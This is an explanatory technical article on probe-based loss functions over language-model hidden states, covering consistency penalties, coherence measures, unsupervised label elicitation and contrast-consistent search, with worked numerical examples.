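# Loss functions that combine logical consistency and factual grounding over the hidden representations of language models

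## What does it mean to put a loss on hidden representations?

A loss is a formula that turns a model's errors into a single number, and training changes the model to reduce that number. A language model's loss usually compares the words the model predicts with the words a text actually contains. A loss on hidden representations is instead computed from the vectors that the model produces on the way to its words. Researchers use such losses to find or shape internal estimates of truth that agree with one another (logical consistency) or with facts from outside the model (factual grounding).

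### From a sentence to a number

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It might split "Iron is a metal." into five tokens, counting the full stop. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives a range of 12 to 96 or more layers and describes a token's path through them as a residual stream. This is a running vector at the token's position, from which the parts of each layer take their input and to which they add their output. The token's hidden representation at a given layer, also called its hidden state or activation, is this vector's value at that layer.

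The hidden representations of even a short text contain many numbers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two openly available models has 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers for each token at each layer. The five tokens of "Iron is a metal." therefore produce 518,400 numbers.

Position matters as well as depth. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector for "Iron" cannot reflect the later word "metal", so it holds no information about whether the sentence is true. The vector at the last token can reflect the whole sentence, so many experiments on truth use only the last token, including those in *DePass* (2025), a paper on tracing features through a model's layers.

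Nothing in those 2,880 numbers carries the label "true". To get a truth value out of them, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden representation as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the hidden representation, θ contains the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The readout p is the probability that the probe assigns to the statement being true. The weights also define a direction in activation space, and moving h in that direction raises p. If true and false statements separate along it, θ is a truth direction.

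Now a loss can enter. With a label from outside, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p for a true statement and −ln(1 − p) for a false one. Suppose the readout for the iron sentence is 0.14. The label is "true", so the loss is 1.97. Had the label been "false", the loss would have been only 0.15. (The figures come from a worked example in lecture slides from Wellesley College.)

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Training moves every number a small step against its slope, all at once, then computes the slopes again. The Wellesley slides compare this to a walker in a river canyon who looks around for the steepest way down and takes it.

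### Which weights move

For the cross-entropy loss the gradients are short enough to write out. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one:

∂L/∂θ = (p − y)·h  and  ∂L/∂h = (p − y)·θ

The first formula is used to update the probe, and the second to update the hidden representation. With a readout of 0.14 and the label "true", the common factor is −0.86, so a step against the gradient either shifts θ towards h or shifts h along θ. Updating the probe and updating the representation lead to quite different research designs.

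In the frozen design, training uses only the first formula and updates only the probe, leaving the language model unchanged. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses this design for contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) trains a probe to recover which of nine sentences the experimenters injected into a model's activations, then compares the probe's answer with the model's own. Frozen training gives the researcher a measuring instrument but doesn't change the text the model produces.

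In the trained design, the gradient continues past the probe into the weights of the layers below the hidden representation. Those layers recompute the representation for every text, so training can only change it by changing their weights. Backpropagation starts from the second formula and computes the gradient for those weights. After the step, the iron sentence produces a vector that lies further along θ. The vectors for other sentences change too, because the same weights process all of them. One method of this kind, activation consistency training, trains a model to keep its activations the same when an irrelevant cue is added to a prompt.

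The trained design is more ambitious and harder to interpret. The same drop in loss may mean that the model now represents iron as a metal, or only that the vector has moved to a place where this particular probe gives a high number.

Probes also go out of date as a model changes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward, with no probe in the training objective. A probe fitted to the original model and kept fixed fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while one refitted at every checkpoint fell only to 0.792. The paper does not interpret the difference as a split between information that moved and information that vanished. Either kind of probe would still be difficult to use in a loss, because a fixed probe measures the model less well as training proceeds, and refitting the probe changes the objective during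 training.

### Consistent sets and true sets

Logical consistency is agreement of truth values, or probabilities, with the logical relations between statements. It is indifferent to whether the statements are true. Consider this set:

- A magpie is a fish.
- Every fish has gills.
- A magpie has gills.

The third statement follows from the first two and nothing in the set conflicts, yet the first and the third are false. Compare a second set:

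- An ostrich is a bird.
- All birds can fly.
- An ostrich cannot fly.

Each of these statements sounds plausible on its own, but they cannot all be true. We can tell from logic alone that at least one is false, but we need to know some zoology to identify which one.

Language models have produced contradictions of this sort. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the question-answering model Macaw, which answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?" It also cites Llama-2 70B, which answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not one. Both models are now old, so the examples don't show how common the fault is today.

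Papers define logical consistency in different ways. Cheng and colleagues count contradictions of a knowledge base as failures of logical consistency, and reserve factual consistency for agreement with single facts in such a base. A narrower definition, which covers only the relations between statements, is more useful for building a loss because it separates what needs outside facts from what does not.

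Training texts often contradict one another, but models trained on them still tend to favour the correct answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) identifies internally consistent errors as a case where this tendency may fail. A consistency loss does not help in that case, because a coherent set of errors already satisfies it.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tested ten models and found that their judgements of whether an argument is valid depend partly on how believable its content is. Without step-by-step reasoning, all ten showed this content effect, which ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 on the paper's scale. With step-by-step reasoning, the range fell to between −0.006 and 0.147. So a probe trained to detect validity may well pick up some plausibility too, or vice versa.

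### The three-term form

A loss that aims at both properties, and at keeping the model useful, has the general form

L = L_task + α·L_logic + β·L_fact

L_task is the ordinary training loss. It compares the model's predicted words with the words of the text, and is included to keep the model writing competently. L_logic takes the readouts of two or more related statements and the relation between them, such as one negating the other. It does not require truth values. L_fact compares readouts with facts from outside the model, such as labelled facts or entries in a knowledge base. The weights α and β set the relative weight of each added term, and a weight of zero removes its term. The frozen design has no L_task because the model does not change.

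A small calculation shows what each loss does. Let p₁ and p₂ be the readouts for "Iron is a metal" and "Iron is not a metal". In this example, L_logic is (p₁ + p₂ − 1)², the penalty that Burns and colleagues use for a statement and its negation. L_fact is −ln p₁, which uses a label for the first statement only.

| State of the readouts | p₁ | p₂ | L_logic | L_fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and true | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
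| Consistent and false | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Contradictory | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |

Three of the four rows have a perfect L_logic score, but one of those three is false. The contradictory row's L_fact score is nearly as good as the true row's.

The weights matter when the model cannot satisfy both terms at once. With α = β = 1, the contradictory row has a loss of 0.60 and the consistent falsehood has a loss of 3.00. When α is more than about six times β, the consistent falsehood has the lower loss of the two. The true row has the lowest loss of all for any positive β, but training is not guaranteed to reach it.

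A failure of this type has occurred in practice, though with a loss that was applied to outputs and used paraphrases instead of logical relations. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the loss rewarded only identical predictions for two wordings of a question. The model came to answer "Yes" to every question, regardless of the image, and its accuracy fell to chance. This is a degenerate solution, which makes the loss small without achieving its purpose. The remedy in the paper was a second term, weighted by λ, that compared the predictions with correct answers.

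The two added terms, L_fact and L_logic, are more alike mathematically than they look. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) translates logical statements into losses by a fixed recipe. Applied to the rule "this example has this label", the recipe produces ordinary cross-entropy. L_fact and L_logic therefore differ in where their truth values come from.

### Why look inside the model

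The loss is defined on hidden representations, rather than more simply on the model's answers, because training on text or ratings can pull answers away from the truth, as Burns and colleagues argue. A model that learns to imitate human writing may reproduce common misconceptions, and one that learns to win high ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. In either case, the model's activations might still carry the correct information, because information about what is true is useful for many of its predictions.

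Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this when they put wrongly answered questions before a prompt. Most of their models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of their probe on UnifiedQA's hidden states did not drop (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes of activations with the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. On statements with negations, the probes recovered the truth at or near the maximum in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training fixed their answers. When the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the probes separated the texts well, but post-training made the answers worse on average. The gap between activations and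 answers therefore varies, and ordinary training can close or widen it.

The main objection is that activations may not encode truth in a form that a loss can use. Burns and colleagues state that their method presupposes hidden representations from which a supervised probe could learn the answers. This often holds on common test sets. The supervised probes in *DePass* frequently exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle and later layers of several Llama and Qwen models. But high accuracy shows only that the information can be extracted. Laubrock's base models encoded the truth of negated statements in their activations but did not use it in their answers, so a loss that changes the readout might not change the answers.

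The meaning of a direction may also change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) studied a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B. During conversations about consciousness and about chakras, the two kinds of answer swapped positions along this direction. After the chakra conversation, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. In such a conversation, a loss that pushes activations along the original direction would push them towards the false answers. This seems to be the more serious difficulty, since a probe could pass every test on single statements and still fail during a conversation.

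### What exists so far

No published method appears to train a whole language model with both added terms on its hidden states. Most existing losses include only one of these terms, or apply to outputs. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) comes close. It fine-tunes a model on facts and rules together, using a semantic loss that penalises probability on forbidden combinations of truth values, but it takes those probabilities from the model's outputs rather than its hidden states.

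Other papers put weights on their loss terms but do not apply the loss to hidden states. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a weight α for a term that keeps a model consistent with its first stated belief in a guessing game, and a weight β for a cross-entropy term. It also tests each term alone. Its "probes" are questions to the model, not classifiers on activations. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, penalises differences between a model's output scores for a simple and a complex wording of the same syllogism.

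*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that resembles the three-term form, but uses it to choose among answers. The formula adds an answer's likelihood to λ times a consistency score, which is 1 if every constraint holds, including agreement with a knowledge base, and 0 otherwise. This score works for ranking finished answers, but not for training by gradient descent, because a small change in a probability almost never changes the score, so its gradient is almost always zero. A training loss needs a penalty that decreases gradually as contradictions become smaller.

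## How can consistency be measured without formal logic or an answer key?

To compute a penalty for contradictions, a researcher must know how two statements are related, but not whether either is true or how to write them in formal logic. Researchers usually construct the texts so that they know the relation in advance. For example, if one text answers a question with "Yes" and another answers it with "No", they cannot both be right, whatever the correct answer is.

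### Constructing related texts

Writing questions from a template gives the most reliable relations between them. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. The ranges do not overlap and together cover every possible return, so the relations between the questions follow from how the ranges are defined. But few subjects have such a regular structure.

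Language models can write related texts on almost any subject. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took forecasting questions from prediction markets and news articles and had GPT-4o write their negations, conjunctions and other combinations. They then used a language model to reject faulty sets, such as a supposed negation whose conditions were not the opposite of the original's. An inference model, which is a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, can instead find relations between existing sentences. In both cases, the reliability of the relation depends on the model that supplied it.

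Checks that a paraphrase preserves meaning can be weak. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), two language models reworded mathematical statements. The paper treats cosine similarities of roughly 62–78% between sentence vectors as confirmation that the meaning was preserved. But changing "at least" to "at most" can make a theorem false while leaving most of its words, and probably most of its vector, unchanged.

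Errors in constructing statement pairs show up in the measure as contradictions that the model did not make. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) describes one of its datasets as consisting strictly of negations. The extended version (2025) lists sample pairs, including "Single mothers are not responsible parents" and "Single mothers raise their children responsibly." Read as claims about all single mothers, both are false. A probe that correctly gave each a score of 0.05 would incur a negation penalty of (0.05 + 0.05 − 1)² = 0.81, close to the maximum of 1. Training on a loss that included this pair would push one or both of the correct scores towards an error.

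### Penalties for implication and conjunction

If A implies B, then B holds in every situation in which A holds, so A cannot be the more probable of the two:

p(A) ≤ p(B), with penalty max(0, p(A) − p(B))²

"An ostrich is a bird" implies "An ostrich is an animal", so the readout for the second statement should be at least as high as the readout for the first. Readouts of 0.9 and 0.7 violate this condition by 0.2, which is squared to give a loss of 0.04. If the readouts are 0.7 and 0.9 instead, the condition holds and the loss is zero.

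For a conjunction, the readouts of the two parts set a lower and an upper bound:

max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B))

The upper bound holds because "A and B" implies A and implies B. The lower bound holds because the conjunction is false only if A is false or B is false, and the probability of that is at most (1 − p(A)) + (1 − p(B)).

If p(A) = 0.7 and p(B) = 0.6, the probability of "A and B" must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. A readout of 0.65 for "A and B" exceeds the upper bound by 0.05, which gives a squared penalty of 0.0025. The penalty's slope is 0.1 with respect to this readout and −0.1 with respect to p(B), so a training step lowers the readout for "A and B", raises p(B), and does not change p(A). The penalty does not depend on which of the two readouts was wrong, so if B is false, the half of the correction that raises p(B) goes in the wrong direction.

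The conjunction penalty also constrains undecided readouts less. When both parts have a readout of 0.95, the conjunction must lie between 0.90 and 0.95 to avoid a penalty, but when both are at 0.5, it can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their checks. Substituting 0.5 into their ten conditions shows that seven hold, including negation, paraphrase, implication and conjunction. One of the three that fail is p(A)·p(B given A) = p(A and B), where the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.5.

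This rule was also among the most informative about accuracy. Violations of it correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters with fewer negation errors were, if anything, slightly less accurate on the news questions. Some of the positive correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy chosen checks did not reliably improve its accuracy.

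### Measuring a whole set at once

A set of readouts can pass every pairwise check and still be inconsistent. Suppose a metal bar is made of iron, copper or tin, and the readouts for the three options are 0.4 each. Any two add up to 0.8, which is allowed, but all three add up to 1.2, which is above the limit of 1.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, measure incoherence as the distance from the readouts to the nearest set of probabilities that obeys all the rules together:

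L*(q) = min over coherent p of Σ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here q contains the readouts, p is a candidate replacement, and ℓ measures how far apart two probabilities are. With ℓ = 2(p − q)², the formula reproduces the negation penalty (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² exactly. It also reproduces the conjunction example above, where p(B) and p(A and B) are both 0.625 in the nearest coherent set and the loss is 2·(0.025² + 0.025²) = 0.0025. Hess and Levine propose applying this loss to probes on the hidden states of several layers, using many related statements, each rephrased in several ways.

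They also restate a theorem that gives some reason to care about coherence for its own sake. For any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, using the distance that matches the rule, improves the total score whatever the facts are. However, the guaranteed improvement can be tiny, such as a 0.00125 reduction in squared error in the conjunction example.

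Andrews and Sarkar express the same idea in terms of betting. They treat a model's stated probabilities as prices and compute the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. A smaller profit means the model is more coherent. For example, one model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. A bettor who stakes a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third against the wide one gains 0.011 whatever happens. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but accuracy varied much less than coherence. Across the 15 models, average profits ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, while average squared forecasting errors ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

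The choice of distance also affects how heavily an inconsistency is penalized. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, so the squared negation penalty is 0.01 for each. The logarithmic betting measure of Paleka and colleagues gives about 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second. The same error seems worse when one of the probabilities is 1%, and a loss that doesn't account for this will penalize confident contradictions too lightly.

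Like the simple negation penalty, these formulas cannot detect beliefs that are consistent but false. For example, they would not catch the error of Andrews and Sarkar's imagined forecaster, who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

They also cannot distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in how its probabilities are obtained. For one set of Qwen weights, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a negation violation of 0.293 when the probability came from the first output token and 0.122 when the model stated it in words. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a probe's scores are not necessarily degrees of belief, and that a model may have too little support for either a statement or its negation. Low probe scores for both would then be correct but would still incur the negation penalty.

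A conjunction penalty is meaningful only if the probe works on compound sentences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires that a technique that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" also work on the two joined by "and". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests this by training probes on simple statements and evaluating them on conjunctions and disjunctions. It counts a probe as successful if it scores above 0.5 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance. A probe could meet that criterion and still give readouts far too noisy for the bounds above.

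### Agreement across paraphrases

Two wordings of the same claim should have the same probability of being true. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities read out for the two wordings, the penalty is (p₁ − p₂)². This penalty also applies to pairs that Boolean logic does not connect, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

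A loss can also compare the hidden representations directly, without a probe. The two common choices are

squared distance = ‖h₁ − h₂‖²  and  cosine = h₁·h₂ / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

Squared distance depends on the length of the vectors, so a model can reduce it by shrinking them all. Cosine depends only on the angle between them. Neither is a good guide to whether the readouts agree, because the probe responds only to the part of the difference that lies along θ. Take a toy space of two dimensions, with θ = (1, 0) and b = 0:

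| Vectors | Squared distance | Cosine | Readouts | Squared readout gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) and (1, 4) | 36 | 0.99 | 0.73 and 0.73 | 0 |
| (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.21 |

The second pair is much closer by squared distance and almost as close by cosine, yet its readouts fall on opposite sides of 0.5. A vector loss therefore penalises differences in tone or word choice that the model may need for writing its next words, and it can put little or no penalty on a small shift that reverses the readout. A readout loss avoids both problems, but any flaws in the probe also affect the loss.

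Cosine similarity can also fail when one token dominates an averaged vector. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged the vectors of all tokens in a text and found that nearly every pair of words, including random pairs, had a similarity of about 1.000. The cause was a single token near the start with very large activations. The experimenters had to exclude the first position before the measure was useful.

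The choice of layer also matters. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found low similarity between paraphrases in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared representations between pairs of models, giving one model the original sentences and the other an altered version. On average, paraphrasing lowered the similarity from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did. A paraphrase loss on early layers would therefore mostly penalize differences in vocabulary.

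An agreement score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), responses to paraphrased prompts had an average similarity of 0.781 across 42 models, close to the 0.821 for repeated responses to an identical prompt. For hidden representations, the more important comparison is with texts that have different meanings. The definition in *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) therefore requires vectors to be stable under paraphrase and separable between meanings. Without the separability requirement, a model could score perfectly by mapping every sentence to the same vector. Paraphrase agreement still cannot reveal an error that the model repeats in every wording.

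### Mutual predictability

The measures so far require someone to specify a relation for each group of texts. Mutual predictability needs much less. It asks how well a model can guess each label in a dataset from all the other labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use it in a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels D that maximises

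U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

P is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to label yᵢ for text xᵢ when the other labelled examples are in its prompt. I(D) counts the pairs that contradict each other under a simple rule, such as that two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be correct. The weight α starts at 50.

An example in the paper uses two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking unit tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The consistency rule allows four ways to label the four claims. Mutual predictability then favours the labelling in which honesty and correct code are both more harmless, because a model that has one of these labels in its prompt can easily predict the other.

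Trying every labelling is infeasible for thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. It repairs any contradiction by trying the consistent alternatives and keeping the one with the highest score.
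4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls, it accepts with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels, using the 8B model for GSM8K and the 70B model for the other two tasks. They compared the results with training on supplied labels and with contrast-consistent search, the probe method of Burns and colleagues. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

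| Task | Supplied labels | ICM labels | Contrast-consistent probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is a maths solution correct?) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA (is an answer true?) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca (which response is better?) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

The supplied labels for Alpaca came from one human annotator per example, which helps explain how ICM could outperform them. ICM also outperforms the probe by a wide margin, even though the probe's figures are the best across all layers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two consistency measures, because ICM fine-tunes the whole model while the probe leaves it frozen.

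Wen and colleagues found these results suspiciously good, so they reran the method on files with the true labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on another model. They then used ICM labels to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant performed as well on average as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

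Mutual predictability seems to account for most of the performance, while logical consistency guards against giving every example the same label, a degenerate solution that makes all labels easy to predict. When the researchers removed the consistency rule, this solution almost always occurred on Alpaca. It was rare on TruthfulQA, where removing the rule made the results only moderately worse. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates the predictability term to a coherence objective that predicts each label from earlier labels only. The predictability term also uses later labels, but this extra information matters little in a large set of weakly related examples.

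ICM scores labels using the model's output probabilities. It does not use hidden states, and its search moves between discrete labels, so it provides no gradient that could change the hidden representations. It is relevant here as a measure of consistency and a possible source of pseudo-labels.

ICM fails on concepts that are not already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) documents the opposite problem in other unsupervised methods, which can pick up a salient concept that has nothing to do with truth.

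### Testing a probe with reversed statements

Sadiekh and colleagues train a contrast-consistent probe on a frozen model's hidden states and test whether its readouts stay coherent when a statement is reversed. Each safe statement S has a harmful counterpart H, and each appears once followed by "Yes" (+) and once by "No" (−), so the probe gives four readouts per pair. Agreeing with the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so p(S+) should be close to p(H−), and p(S−) close to p(H+).

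Polar-Consistency (PC) measures the deviation from this pattern:

PC = ½ [(p(S+) − p(H−))² + (p(S−) − p(H+))²] · sign(Δ₁) · sign(Δ₂)

where Δ₁ = p(S+) − p(H+) and Δ₂ = p(H−) − p(S−). Both differences are positive if the probe favours the safe statement, and both are negative if it favours the harmful one. If the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other, PC becomes negative. Small positive values are good.

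The Contradiction Index (CI) is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = p(S+)·p(H+) + p(S−)·p(H−)

The first four rows below contain illustrative values from the paper, and the last row follows from the formulas. Readouts that should agree are next to each other.

| Readouts | p(S+) | p(H−) | p(S−) | p(H+) | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
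| Favour the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accept both statements | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.84 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear polarity | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A probe that favours safe statements and one that favours harmful ones get nearly the same PC and CI scores. A completely undecided probe also gets a perfect PC score, and the best CI score goes to the fourth row, where the readouts make little sense. The extended version therefore warns against relying on one metric and combines both with accuracy at separating safe from harmful statements.

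The study covered 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, DeBERTa, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe separated the statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Models with instruction tuning or similar fine-tuning scored better on all three metrics. In the larger models, layers that reached 75% accuracy had a median PC of 0.055 and a median CI of 0.410, which is not far from the 0.50 of an undecided probe. If the readouts were perfectly symmetrical, that CI would correspond to about 0.71 for the favoured statement and 0.29 for the other.

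As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt", as in "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles." In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average. Switching between direct negations and freer rewordings changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. "Not" occurs in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, so a probe could not have separated them by that word alone. The readouts of these models therefore seem to depend on how negation changes the meaning of the sentence.

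The control worked less well elsewhere. The extended version reports that, in a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, "ttt" produced much the same geometric pattern as "not", which suggests the pattern had little to do with negation. Other replacements, including "moo", "432" and a row of slashes, had no uniform effect on PC and CI in small models. Even where the control succeeds, it cannot show that the probe has found truth. The statements are labelled as safe or harmful, and a direction that tracks what is socially acceptable to say would respond to "not" in the same way.

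## How does a consistency loss find a truth direction?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a truth direction by training a probe on contrast pairs. Later researchers have studied what each part of its loss contributes.

### From a question to two vectors

The method starts with a list of yes–no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Any two mutually exclusive answers work, so for film reviews the pair can end in "positive" and "negative". The language model processes both texts, and the researcher keeps the hidden representation of each text's last token, h⁺ and h⁻.

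These two vectors differ in at least two respects. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. A probe that merely detected the word "Yes" would give perfectly opposite readouts for every pair and know nothing about cats. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average all the Yes vectors and subtract that average, μ⁺, from each of them. They do the same separately for the No vectors:

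h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺  and  h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

They also rescale the vectors, but consider this step less essential. The subtraction makes each group average zero along every direction, so no direction can separate all the Yes texts from all the No texts.

In a toy model, each text is represented by one number. The word "Yes" adds 3 and "No" subtracts 3, while a true statement adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1. Suppose four questions, each paired with both answers, have the right answers Yes, Yes, No, No. The Yes texts then have the values 4, 4, 2, 2, which average 3, and the No texts have the values −4, −4, −2, −2, which average −3. Subtracting each group's average from its values leaves 1, 1, −1, −1 for the Yes texts and −1, −1, 1, 1 for the No texts, so true texts are now positive and false texts negative.

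It works this neatly only because half of the right answers are "Yes". If all four right answers were "Yes", the Yes texts would all have the value 4 and the No texts −4, and subtraction would leave only zeros. If three were, the pairs for those three questions would be at 0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as before, and other variation in the vectors could more easily reverse them. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* describes this problem and tests it on two of the original datasets. Performance dropped considerably once the split reached 20/80 on film reviews and 10/90 on a textual inference dataset. Burns and colleagues balanced all of their datasets, which requires labels. A question like "Is this plan catastrophic to humanity?" should have the answer "No" almost every time, so the method would be least reliable on the kind of question people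 would like to use it for.

### The two loss terms

The probe is the linear one with a sigmoid from the first section, p(x) = σ(θ·h̃ + b). For each contrast pair, the loss is the sum of two terms:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Training minimises the average of this sum over all pairs. The consistency term is the negation penalty again. The confidence term is small when at least one of the two readouts is close to 0.

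| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | L_consistency | L_confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only the consistency term, a probe could reach zero loss by setting θ and b to zero, which makes both readouts 0.5 for every pair. The confidence term penalizes those readouts, but on its own it would let a probe reject both answers to every question, as in the fourth row. The sum of the two terms is zero only when the probe fully accepts one answer and fully rejects the other.

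A probe that outputs 0.4 for every input has a loss of 0.20, slightly below 0.25. This is the lowest loss a probe can reach without using its input, so a probe with a lower average loss must be using some information in the vectors, though that information may not be whether the statements are true.

For the first row, the slope of the loss is 0.2 with respect to p(x⁺) and 0.8 with respect to p(x⁻). If training could adjust the readouts directly, a small step would lower both, but it would lower p(x⁻), which starts at 0.3, four times as much. Once their sum fell below 1, the consistency term would begin to raise the larger readout, and the pair would move towards 1 and 0. But all the pairs share one θ, so training has to find a direction that separates the two readouts in most pairs at once. Burns and colleagues start from a random θ, train for 1,000 passes through the data, and repeat this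 ten times. They keep the run with the lowest loss, which they can identify without labels.

### From readouts to answers

The two readouts for a question may not add up to exactly 1, so the final prediction averages the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

p̃ = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

For readouts of 0.8 and 0.3 this gives 0.75, so the prediction is "Yes". Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, simplify the rule. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) exceeds p(x⁻), which happens exactly when

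θ·(h̃⁺ − h̃⁻) > 0

The constant b cancels out, so only the difference between the two vectors matters. Readouts of 0.45 and 0.40 give the same answer as readouts of 0.99 and 0.01. The probe does not need to put true and false statements on opposite sides of 0.5, and Fry and colleagues show a case in which it does not.

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, although they represent opposite answers. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every readout p into 1 − p. If the readouts of each pair add up to 1, this swaps the two and leaves the loss unchanged. Training can therefore divide the questions into two groups but cannot determine which group has the answer "Yes".

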